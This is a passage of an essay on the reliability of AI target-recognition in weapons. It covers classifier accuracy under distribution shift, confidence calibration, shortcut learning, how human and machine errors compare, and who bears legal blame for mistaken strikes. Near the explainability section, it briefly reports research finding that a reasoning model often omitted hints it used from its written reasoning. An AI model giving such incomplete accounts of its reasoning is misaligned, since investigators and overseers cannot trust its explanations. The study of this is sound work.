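Satellite images have proved harder. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which a classifier must assign images to 62 kinds of land use, such as airports and burial sites. With ordinary training, accuracy was about 47 percent on test images that differed from the training data, roughly nine points lower than on images similar to the training data. In the worst region it was 31 percent. The classifier used a network design from 2015, so the absolute figures understate what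 current models can do.

Newer models lose accuracy too. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and then adapted to particular tasks. The tests covered 11 tasks and five kinds of shift away from the training conditions. Performance was consistently around 20 percent worse under unfamiliar conditions, whatever the model's size or design. General-purpose image models were about as robust as the geospatial ones.

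The steepest fall in accuracy is in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026). Shaya trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. It was right 96.8 percent of the time on new images from the training scenes, but only 22.8 percent of the time in scenes it had not been trained on. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on the background alone, it still named the right vehicle 75.6 percent of the time in familiar scenes, but only 6.9 percent of the time in new ones. The network had been using the ground around a vehicle to identify it, which led to wrong answers in new scenes. Hiding the background instead raised accuracy in new scenes from 22.8 to 30.8 percent.

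Pretraining on more radar data did not solve this problem in Shaya's test. A network that its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 16.8 percent in the new scenes. Telling apart 40 similar cars, vans and trucks is harder than telling a tank from an ambulance, so a weapon that has to distinguish fewer types of target might do much better. But nobody could have predicted the fall from the score of 96.8 percent.

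### The Air Force's missile recogniser

The best-known military example is an American test that Major General Daniel Simpson of the Air Force described in December 2021. According to Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, developers first gave an experimental program angled views of one surface-to-surface missile. They then switched to a different sensor and had the program look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

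The 90 percent was the program's confidence in its own answers. Nobody had measured it as a success rate, though people often retell the case as a fall in accuracy from 90 percent to 25. This makes the case more worrying for a weapon that fires when a confidence score passes a threshold, because a threshold of 0.9 works as intended only if about nine in ten such answers are right, and here about three in four were wrong.

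Simpson's account is brief, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it can't show which change lowered the accuracy. Shaya's experiments isolate the angle. When the radar's downward viewing angle was 15 degrees away from the nearest one in the training data, accuracy averaged 57 percent. It averaged 39 percent at a gap of 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. The last figure is close to Simpson's only by coincidence, since the sensors and tasks differed, but both results suggest that a classifier may fail on a familiar object seen from a new direction.

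### Why the right images are missing

Russia and China hide their missile launchers, so developers cannot collect more images of them on demand, as a driverless-car company can by sending out more cars to photograph pedestrians. Defense One's report adds that armed forces often have many images of one type, such as overhead drone video, and very few of any other. Developers fill gaps with artificial images, but these can differ from real ones in ways that affect a classifier's performance.

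In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested whether public models and civilian images could make up for the shortage. The team, from European research institutes and defence companies including Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, filmed tanks, other vehicles and people in France and Norway, partly in snow, and ran fast public detection programs on the footage. The programs only had to find "persons" and "vehicles", without separating tanks from cars, but the best one's average precision, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, was just under 30 percent. The team concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

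Some people are even harder to represent in training data than missile launchers. IHL forbids attacking soldiers who are surrendering, or who are too badly wounded to fight and are no longer trying to. They still wear their uniforms and may have a rifle beside them. Soldiers may surrender by raising their arms, showing a white cloth or crawling slowly towards the other side, and this may last only seconds. Actors can raise their hands for a camera, but they can't safely reproduce how people move after a serious injury. Real combat footage is hard to label because a person lying still could be dead, wounded or hiding.

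The nearest evidence on such rare cases again comes from Shaya's radar images. In one experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images from the angle used in the test and the other ten didn't. When the gap between the ten types' training angle and the test angle was 45 degrees, accuracy on them was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images from the test angle. The network labeled about 90 percent of their images as one or another of the 30 well-covered types. If the same effect holds for images of people, a classifier trained on thousands of images of fighters and a handful of surrendering soldiers will tend to label a surrendering soldier as a fighter. This is an analogy and should be tested directly.

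### How bias against a group enters

A scarcity of images can also raise the error rate for a whole group of people. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of civilians overall. The rate could still be 1 percent for nine tenths of the population and 11 percent for an ethnic minority that makes up the other tenth. The average does not show this difference, which matters if one asks, as Simpson and Müller do, whether a weapon distributes risk fairly.

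The simplest cause is that the minority hardly appears in the training images. Another is that the people who label the images share a prejudice, which the classifier learns. Developers may also use a feature that is easy to measure in place of one that is hard to see. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional strike that uses real types of technology. Software watches four people load boxes into trucks and classifies them as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. The label could be accurate for all four without showing whether any of them fights. If the army then records the dead as combatants, that assumption will enter the next training set as fact.

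Recent general-purpose models show geographic bias too. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that choose among given labels, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. On everyday photographs, the four models with downloadable weights were more accurate than older, specially trained ones, but their errors clustered more by place. The researchers also gave the models only locations and asked them to rate the residents' intelligence, morality and work ethic, among other things. All six gave lower ratings to places with worse living conditions, with infant mortality as the proxy.

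The finding by Wongso and colleagues matters more for systems that score people as suspected militants, such as Lavender, than for weapons that detect tanks, which don't have to rate anyone's morality. The study didn't test any military system. It also shows that a model can become more accurate on average without its errors becoming more evenly spread.

### Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and retraining

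A weapon could hold fire in unfamiliar surroundings if its classifier's confidence scores fell whenever its accuracy did. Calibration aims to make those scores match accuracy. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw outputs by a single number before converting them into probabilities. Engineers choose the number that makes the probabilities fit best on images held back from training.

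Those images usually come from the old setting, and the correction may not hold in the new one. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 16 image models and four sets of aerial and satellite images. On clear images, the models were right 84 percent of the time on average, and their confidence was close to that. When the researchers added artificial cloud, accuracy fell to 34 percent at a middle level and 15 percent at the heaviest, which covered the whole image. Confidence fell much less, so almost every model became overconfident.

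Neither temperature scaling nor averaging five separately trained versions of each classifier's final layer fixed this. The averaging probably failed because all five versions relied on the same underlying model. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Discarding low-confidence answers didn't help either, because wrong answers often had high confidence scores. The clouds were synthetic, and the researchers retrained only the last stage of each model, so other systems may do better. Still, a confidence threshold is a poor safeguard if the change that causes the errors also leaves the scores high.

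Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the training data before trusting its label. A detector can compare the network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on familiar ones. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024), Ekim and colleagues tested such a detector on satellite images. In one trial they trained the network on the western half of a region and treated the eastern half as unfamiliar. In another they trained it on nine kinds of land and held back a tenth kind.

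Researchers in such experiments decide in advance what counts as unfamiliar, but nobody does this in war, where many new things are harmless. A detector that flags every new roof colour would keep the weapon from ever attacking, and a more tolerant one might fail to flag an ambulance of an unknown make. Even a perfect detector of strange images would miss the other two forms of shift, because every face in the market town may look like a face from the training set, and the farmers' pickup may look exactly like the fighters'.

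Simpler checks can catch some mismatches. Shaya proposes comparing the radar's angle, which is always available to the system, with the angles in the training data, and sending the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. This doesn't require a better network. A drone without a radio link can't send images to an analyst, but its makers could program it not to attack outside the angles, regions and seasons in which they had tested it.

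Retraining on local images is the most direct remedy, but those images are scarcest at the start of a war. Retraining can also improve one use at the expense of another. When Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detection programs on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities, the programs got better at finding people and vehicles from the air but worse at finding them from the ground. Shaya's experiment with the missing vehicle types suggests that if an army quickly collects local images of enemy trucks but none of local ambulances, retraining could make a program more likely to classify the ambulances as trucks.

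Jiang and colleagues tried to adapt classifiers to new places without any local labels. Their method trains a separate classifier on each source of data and gives more weight to the classifiers whose training images look most like the new images. This raised accuracy on the satellite benchmark from 47 to 50 percent, but by less than one point in the worst region. The method assumes that places that look alike have similar rules linking images to labels, with the difference between two places' rules being at most a constant times the difference in their visual style. Two valleys with the same fields, roads and pickups break that assumption if the trucks carry militia in one and harvest workers in the other, and only someone who knows the valleys can supply the right labels.

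### Soldiers in an unfamiliar country

Soldiers also carry old assumptions into new places. On July 1, 2002, American aircraft attacked villages in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, where guests at a wedding party had been firing into the air in celebration. Afghan officials said 48 people died. The American military said its aircraft had come under anti-aircraft fire. If the Afghan account is right, this was a case of changed meaning, because gunfire that would signal an attack in another setting was part of the celebration.

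People cope well with some changes that defeat classifiers, particularly a new viewpoint. In *Front-to-Back*, Mots'oehli and Babeli (2026) showed 25 people a vehicle from the front, then had them try to pick it out from at least three candidates seen from behind. They were right 94 percent of the time and were substantially more reliable than seven vision-language models. The volunteers weren't tired or under fire, so the result is weak evidence of how soldiers would do in combat.

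A more important difference is that people can notice when they don't understand a situation. A lieutenant who can't tell whether armed men are militia or wedding guests can ask an interpreter, send someone closer or wait. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former navy pilot, argues that current AI lacks this ability. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) examines crashes of self-driving cars in 2023, most of them in San Francisco. In half, the car had probably braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another third followed unexpected actions by other people. Developers had anticipated neither type before the cars were on real roads. Cummings attributes the second type to the cars' inability to imagine what might happen and drive defensively when a situation is uncertain. Cummings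 proposes physical test ranges for military AI, which would also help states carry out their duty to test weapons before use.

The comparison favours soldiers only when they use this ability. The crew of the Vincennes did not use it, although their screens showed contrary readings, and neither did the team in Kabul, which had eight hours to doubt its first guess. An uncrewed weapon has the advantage that it can move closer and look again, because its side loses only a machine if the threat turns out to be real. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, whom Brookings cites, calls this "tactical patience" and recommends it. But something still has to trigger the second look. A drop in the machine's confidence may not do so, because in Lehmann and colleagues' tests confidence often stayed high even when cloud covered the whole image.

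## Misidentifications no human would make

An alien error is a misidentification that no competent human observer would make on the same scene. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, image models kept labelling pictures of solid cloud, often with high confidence, though any person would have said there was nothing in them to identify. The military ethicist Shannon French describes an everyday case in *War and Technology*, in which software at a summer camp flagged six photos as showing French's daughter. Four did, one showed a child who looked nothing like her, and one showed trees and no children. French calls the two mistakes "errors that no reasonable person could have made".

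### Shortcut learning

A classifier's training does not favour the features a person would use. If every tank in the training images stands on churned mud, the mud predicts "tank" as well as the gun does, and it may be easier to detect. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem. They define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions.

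A classifier can rely on a shortcut and still have high overall accuracy. Suppose that in 97 of every 100 test images the ground and the vehicle point to the same label, and the classifier is right 99 percent of the time. In the other three they conflict, and it is right only 10 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.10, or about 96 percent. Yet if it associates mud with tanks, it will label about nine in ten tractors in muddy fields as tanks, a mistake that anyone looking at the tractor would find absurd. Shaya's radar network, which recognised vehicles largely by the ground around them, was a real case of this kind.

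Image-recognition networks can also use texture as a shortcut. In a 2019 experiment, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues altered pictures so that shape and texture disagreed, for instance by filling a cat's outline with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96 percent of the time. The figure for ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, was only 22 percent, so it relied mostly on texture. The difference has since shrunk. By 2023, Google's much larger ViT-22B matched the shape 87 percent of the time.

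Animals and people also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues mention rats that seemed to be telling colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. The team that followed a white Corolla around Kabul relied on a cue that was easy to spot and only loosely connected with danger, though other people can recognise it as one they might have used themselves.

### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

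Two observers who are both 90 percent accurate may fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. For each image, researchers record only whether each observer was right. They then calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

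Two independent observers with 90 percent accuracy would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so their expected agreement is 82 percent. If they actually agree on 95 percent of images, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. A kappa of 0 means their errors coincide no more often than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that for equally accurate observers, kappa is the share of answers one observer would have to copy from the other, while answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement.

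Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied the measure to convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image classifier, in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*. Ten people and a range of networks sorted 1,280 of the pictures with conflicting shape and texture into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows some of the results. Its last column illustrates each kappa as the overlap between two observers who each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 images, although the real accuracies were different.

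| Observers | Kappa | Mistakes in common, out of 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent observers | 0 | 10 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 | 16 |
| Two people | 0.33 | 40 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 | 74 |

CORnet-S was built to imitate the primate visual system, and researchers had called it the best current model of that system. Yet its errors were nearly the same as those of ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and hardly resembled people's. Networks with quite different designs also made similar errors, with kappas of up to 0.79. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and many kinds of distorted image. The best models were by then more accurate than people on most of the distortions. Training on far more images often made a model's errors more like people's, but a substantial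 difference remained.

Kappa ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. If a soldier and a classifier both mislabel an ambulance, they count as consistent even if the soldier labels it an army truck and the classifier labels it a tank. A low kappa also doesn't show that a machine's errors are absurd, since they may be close calls that people happened to get right.

### How human-like current models' errors are

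*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on black silhouettes of objects such as bears and trucks, using 80 of the 160 pictures from the 2020 study. In 2020, the networks averaged 54 percent accuracy on the full set and people averaged 75 percent. By August 2026, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the people. The average kappa between two people was 0.49, and only four models matched it, led by Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. The other 30 models that beat people on accuracy had a median kappa of about 0.38.

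Part of the remaining difference comes from unequal accuracy. As Klein and colleagues point out, two observers with very different accuracies can't have a high kappa, because one must be right on many images where the other is wrong. People were right on about 72 percent of these silhouettes. A model that was right on 90 percent would disagree with a typical person on at least 18 percent, which caps its kappa at about 0.44, even if it failed only where the person also failed. The part of the difference that comes from a model being more accurate than people is no objection to using it in a weapon.

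The sample is also small. Kappas between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, and Klein and colleagues calculate that even 400 images leave an uncertainty range about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed older results, the difference between people and machines held up, but many reported differences between models did not.

Blur, noise and low contrast are closer to the conditions in which a weapon's camera works. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distorted photographs by how hard people found them. Models trained on both pictures and text, such as CLIP and BLIP, erred most like people, but no model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as people's matched each other's. These were older models, so current ones may err more like people. Under mild distortion, several people often gave the same wrong answer, and sometimes the models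 did too. Under severe distortion, people's wrong answers diverged, so two soldiers looking through heavy dust may find each other's mistakes hard to understand.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that recent models, unlike earlier ones, describe complicated scenes about as well as people do, though they still sometimes misname an object. These measurements make it hard to argue that machine errors are inherently alien. Some current models fail on much the same silhouettes as people. The makers of a particular weapon would have to measure whether its classifier does too, and that classifier may be a small network that fits on a cheap drone, not a frontier model.

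### Failures on easy questions

An average can hide rare, absurd failures, so researchers have also looked for them directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had to have "Shock Value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a model otherwise so capable. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

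*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) tested models on 2,876 questions about pictures that three people had each independently answered correctly. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 66 percent correctly within three tries. It scored 83 percent on telling fine details apart, but no model exceeded 27.5 percent on counting. In a weapon, poor counting would affect proportionality more than distinction, because the expected civilian harm depends on how many people are near the target.

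Both tests show that alien errors persist in the best current models, but not how common they are. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had tripped at least one model in a panel, and Su and colleagues removed those that models found easy. A test made up of optical illusions would similarly exaggerate how often soldiers make mistakes. The choice of images can even create an apparent difference between people and machines, as *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) explains. In 2016, a team led by Shimon Ullman cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people no longer recognised the object. At the last step, people's success rate fell by 71 percentage points and that of machines by only 14, which suggested a basic difference between the two. In later work with crops that a machine had selected, the network's success rate fell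 sharply and people's fell only slightly.

Models tend to repeat their strange errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that models asked to list the objects in a picture tended to name the same false objects when given the picture again. The correlation between repeated runs ranged from 0.23 to 0.93. Asking a model to review its own list of the items on a computer screen brought no net improvement. A drone will therefore gain little by running an image through the same classifier twice.

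### Whether people can anticipate a machine's mistakes

People may be able to predict machine errors that they would never make themselves. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed participants patterns that other researchers had designed to fool a classifier, many of which look abstract, and asked them to guess which label a machine would give each one. In the first experiment, which offered two labels, participants picked the machine's label about three quarters of the time, and nearly all did better than chance.

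Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data and ran five further experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which varied with the patterns and the task design, and no agreement for some kinds of pattern. Picking the likelier of two labels is also far easier than foreseeing that a certain shawl will cause a weapon to fire. Neither team tested whether operators learn to predict a classifier's errors after working with it for months, a situation closer to military practice.

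People are also somewhat susceptible to these image changes. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, altered photographs too subtly for people to notice but enough to make classifiers err. Participants then saw two altered versions of one photograph and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. They chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance predicts. A change that completely alters a classifier's answer may have only a small effect on a person's judgement, and a person would still not have called the object a cat.

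### What investigators can recover afterwards

After an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the Royal Air Force's inquiry could identify the missile system's rules for classifying targets as one of the causes because people had written those rules. Brookings expects the new difficulty with AI to be the nature of its errors and the limits on explaining them. A trained classifier has no written rules to inspect, but investigators can show it the same image again with one thing changed, which they can't do with a soldier. If blanking out the mud changes the label from "tank" to "tractor", the mud affected the classification. Investigators need both the software and the image for this test, and a drone's explosion may destroy both.

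Some tools automate the procedure. One, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), repeatedly hides random parts of a picture and records how the classifier's score changes, to work out which parts affected it most. In a demonstration recounted by French, they trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then showed its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of the pictures had affected its answers. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

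That was a favourable case, because the researchers had planted the shortcut and it was easy to describe as "snow". If a tool highlights a whole vehicle, investigators still don't know which of its features mattered. Some tools are also misleading. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones and found that some heat maps, which are supposed to show what a network relied on, hardly changed.

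If a model can write, investigators could ask it for its reasons, but its answer may be no more accurate than those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

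Investigators can often establish which part of an image changed the system's answer, but less often why that part had so much influence or which other scenes would cause the same mistake. An armed force most needs to know which other scenes would cause it before launching the next drone.

### Whether a senseless death is a worse wrong

French holds that the kinds of errors a system makes matter ethically, as well as their number. French's example is a system for sorting the wounded that makes fewer mistakes than human medics but consistently underrates the chances of patients of one race or gender. That system would be just as unfair if everyone understood how it worked. French also suggests that machine errors may be harder to guard against than familiar human failings. This is a reason to worry about unintelligible errors, but only because of their consequences. The stronger claim is that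 a death for no reason a human could understand wrongs the victim more, even when the risk and the precautions were the same.

The best support for that claim is the idea that killing in war must respect the person killed. In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow (2016) draws on Thomas Nagel's view that even enemies must stand in a certain relation to each other as persons, and argues that a machine may be unable to stand in that relation. On this view, a soldier who shoots a farmer carrying a pipe has at least judged the farmer to be a threat and can answer for that judgement, whereas if a drone attacks because of the pattern on the farmer's shawl, nobody has made any judgement about the farmer.

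If a shell falls on a farmhouse because the gun barrel was worn, the cause has nothing to do with the family inside. Yet few would say that this family suffered a greater wrong than the Ahmadis in Kabul, whom people watched for hours and misjudged. Sparrow's defenders could reply that nobody aimed the shell at the farmhouse, whereas the drone selected the farmer. That may be a sound objection to targeting without human judgement, but it applies equally when a drone makes a mistake that any soldier might have made, so it isn't specific to alien errors.

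Intelligible reasons can also make a wrong worse. When participants in the laboratory shot unarmed Black men more readily than unarmed white men, the explanation was racial bias, which would not comfort a victim. Conversely, a judgement can be good even if its reasons are unclear. French tells of Colonel Michael Campbell, an American marine in Somalia in 1992, who had orders to destroy three tanks near a poor settlement. The tanks' turrets turned towards the American troops, and Campbell's crews urgently asked to fire. Campbell refused, perhaps on instinct alone. Children who had found the tanks abandoned then climbed out of them.

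Suppose engineers invent a perfect explanation tool ten years after a war and use it to explain every mistaken attack by a weapon. People would then understand why the victims died, but it is hard to believe that the victims would have suffered a lesser wrong. If the tool had existed before the war, engineers could have corrected the flaws and commanders could have kept the weapon away from scenes that triggered them. This suggests that understanding a weapon's mistakes matters because it lets people prevent them.

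Potential victims can anticipate some of the mistakes soldiers make. A farmer who knows that soldiers mistake pipes for weapons can carry the pipe low and walk slowly. Nobody can take such care against a classifier that reacts to a pattern on cloth. Even if soldiers and classifiers had equal error rates, civilians would have more control over their danger when facing soldiers, which an average error rate doesn't measure. This advantage is limited, since Zemari Ahmadi could not have known what loading water containers into a white car would look like from above.

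Mistakes that no competent observer would make can be easier to supervise, because any competent observer who looks at the image will catch them. In the illustration with 100 mistakes each, a person checking ResNet-50's errors would miss about 16 of them, while a person checking another person's errors would miss about 40. This works only if the checker studies the image and doesn't defer to the label. When a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003, the operator approved the system's recommendation without independently examining the available information, according to a study that Brookings cites. A drone without a radio link has no human checker, so it loses this benefit.

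Survivors also have a claim to an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that institutions owe people explanations because people need them to stand up for their own interests. A bereaved family needs to know what happened in order to demand compensation or a change in practice, whether or not the law blames anyone. A force that fields a weapon knowing it won't be able to explain the weapon's mistakes fails such families in advance, which is a further wrong to the living. Armed forces can also leave families without an explanation when the error isn't alien. The mistake at Minab appears to have been an outdated database entry, which anyone can understand, but the parents are still waiting for the Pentagon's report.

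## When an unpredictable error is someone's fault

People don't usually blame someone for a harm that nobody could have foreseen. If a drone attacks a farmer because of the pattern on his shawl, the commander who launched it can truthfully say that nobody expected this. But the commander probably did expect the drone to make some mistakes, and may even have known how often. Whether anyone is at fault depends largely on whether blame requires expecting the particular mistake or only expecting that some mistakes would happen.

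### A soldier's honest mistake

On October 3, 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a Taliban-held building several hundred metres away. Their equipment had led them to an empty field, so they searched nearby for a building that matched a verbal description. The hospital was on a list of protected sites, but the crew had taken off without the list. The American investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people received administrative penalties and nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel explained that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

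As the Kunduz case illustrates, an attack can violate IHL without being a war crime. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The crime under Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), is "intentionally directing attacks" against them. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses someone only if it removes this mental element, which an honest mistake does. A soldier who sincerely takes an ambulance for a tank did not intend to attack an ambulance. Heller (2023) adds that this holds even if the belief was grossly negligent, as when a soldier shoots a small child after mistaking a stuffed animal for a grenade.

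Courts have disagreed about whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough to convict someone of a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. Judges at the ICC have mostly read Article 30 as excluding recklessness. Many countries punish even negligent killing under national law, as manslaughter or a similar offence, but prosecutors rarely apply these laws to attacks in combat.

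IHL is stricter than the criminal law, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions even from an attacker who doesn't intend to harm civilians. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A careless attacker can therefore put a state in breach of IHL without committing a war crime. If the attacker took every feasible precaution and still made a mistake, there was probably neither a breach nor a war crime.

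None of these rules depends on how strange a mistake is, but they fit a soldier's mistake better than a drone's because they assume that someone held a false belief about the target. When a drone classifies a tractor as a military truck, perhaps nobody held any belief about the tractor. The commander may have believed only that the drone would misidentify a small share of vehicles, which was true. Such a commander can't plead a mistake of fact as a soldier can, and has to defend the decision to take the risk. That decision could matter a great deal under the Galić standard, but it would usually matter less at the ICC, because taking a risk isn't the same as intending the harm.

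### One vehicle in a thousand

Civil courts have long decided how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be liable for it. In Edinburgh, workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted burned him severely. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Britain's highest court held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't. Similarly, the details of a weapon's error can be unforeseeable even when people can foresee that errors of the same kind will happen at a roughly known rate.

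Suppose reviewers tell a commander that a drone misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a military truck, and that nobody knows why. If the commander's drones encounter 5,000 civilian vehicles over a month, they will attack five on average. If the errors are independent, the probability that they attack at least one is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3 percent. The commander can then be almost certain that the drones will attack a civilian vehicle, even without knowing which one.

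Treating this near certainty as intent under Article 30 would greatly expand the crime, even though the commander arguably meets its test of being aware that wrongful attacks will occur in the ordinary course of events. An artillery commander who orders 5,000 shells fired also knows that some will land on the wrong house, and this knowledge alone doesn't amount to intentionally directing attacks at civilians. It is more natural to count the five expected wrongful attacks as civilian harm when judging proportionality. But the proportionality rule covers "incidental" losses, and its wording leaves open whether these include harm to a civilian whom the weapon selected by mistake.

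The duty to take precautions applies more clearly, and the commander can fulfil it without knowing what causes the errors. If 4,000 of the 5,000 vehicles pass on market days, keeping the drones away on those days reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks from five to one. If piloted aircraft could do the same job and their crews misidentify one vehicle in 2,000, the commander should normally send the crews. If the crews misidentify one in 500, the drones are the more careful choice, even though their mistakes are harder to understand.

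Blame also depends on what everyone else knew. The table varies the facts of the example.

| What people knew | Who is most plausibly at fault |
|---|---|
| Everyone knew the rate and nobody knew the cause. The commander limited the drones' use and had no safer option. | Probably nobody |
| The developer knew that most errors involved one make of ambulance, and hid this. | The developer |
| The reviewer knew that all the tests had taken place in summer, but approved the drone for winter without a warning. | The reviewer, and the state that relied on the review |
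| The commander learned that the drones had hit three tractors that week, and sent them back over the same farmland. | The commander |
| The commander avoided asking about errors so as not to know the answer. | The commander |

Heller discusses a case much like the developer with a secret. A weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about this weakness, but the programmer did. Heller says the programmer could be convicted of aiding and abetting a war crime, so there is no gap in accountability. But if the officer committed no crime, it is unclear what crime the programmer aided, and Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Prosecutors might do better to argue that the programmer committed the crime through the officer, which Article 25 allows even if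 the officer is innocent. They would still have to prove intent, and a programmer who kept quiet to protect a contract may not have had it.

The commander who kept using the drones after the tractors were hit has a weaker excuse. Heller accepts that an operator could hardly plead ignorance after seeing a weapon behave unpredictably, especially if its behavior had violated the law. The commander still doesn't know the cause, but now knows which vehicles and landscape carry a risk of another mistaken strike. As for the commander who avoided asking, Devitt (2022) holds that uninformed people are not to blame unless they prevented the information from reaching them.

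Almost any accident is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough, since everyone knows that things go wrong in war, and none is foreseeable if it is described narrowly enough. A sensible test is whether the person knew enough to act differently. Someone who knows that the drones have a one-in-1,000 error rate, rather than just that war is dangerous, knows enough to justify limiting where and how often they fly.

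An unforeseeable kind of error can also become foreseeable as evidence accumulates. In *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (2016), Scherer imagines a weapon that has learned in one war that houses with certain features often shelter snipers. In another city it destroys a house with those features and kills ten civilians. Local soldiers would have known that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper. None of the officers involved had seen such a weapon fail before, and Scherer doubts that they "should have known" what this one would do, as the rule on command responsibility requires. That doubt was reasonable in 2016, but an officer today could know from published tests that classifiers often fail in places they weren't trained on, and would have less excuse for sending such a weapon to a new city without local trials.

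The same reasoning applies to soldiers, because an army knows that tired, frightened people misidentify targets even though it can't predict which soldier will shoot whom. But commanders can order tired soldiers to rest, whereas if nobody knows what causes a machine's errors, they can only limit the weapon's use, add checks or decide not to use it. With such a machine, more of the potential fault therefore lies in the decision to deploy it, and less in what happens at the moment of attack.

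### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that sometimes nobody will be to blame. Sparrow's premise is that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, above all each civilian death, because enemies deserve at least that much respect and grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. Sparrow imagines an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't to blame if they warned buyers that the machine might choose wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices they couldn't predict. The commanding officer isn't to blame either, having had no control over the machine's decision. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer in a way that matters morally. Sparrow compares such machines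 to child soldiers, who can act independently enough that their commanders don't control them, but can't bear full responsibility.

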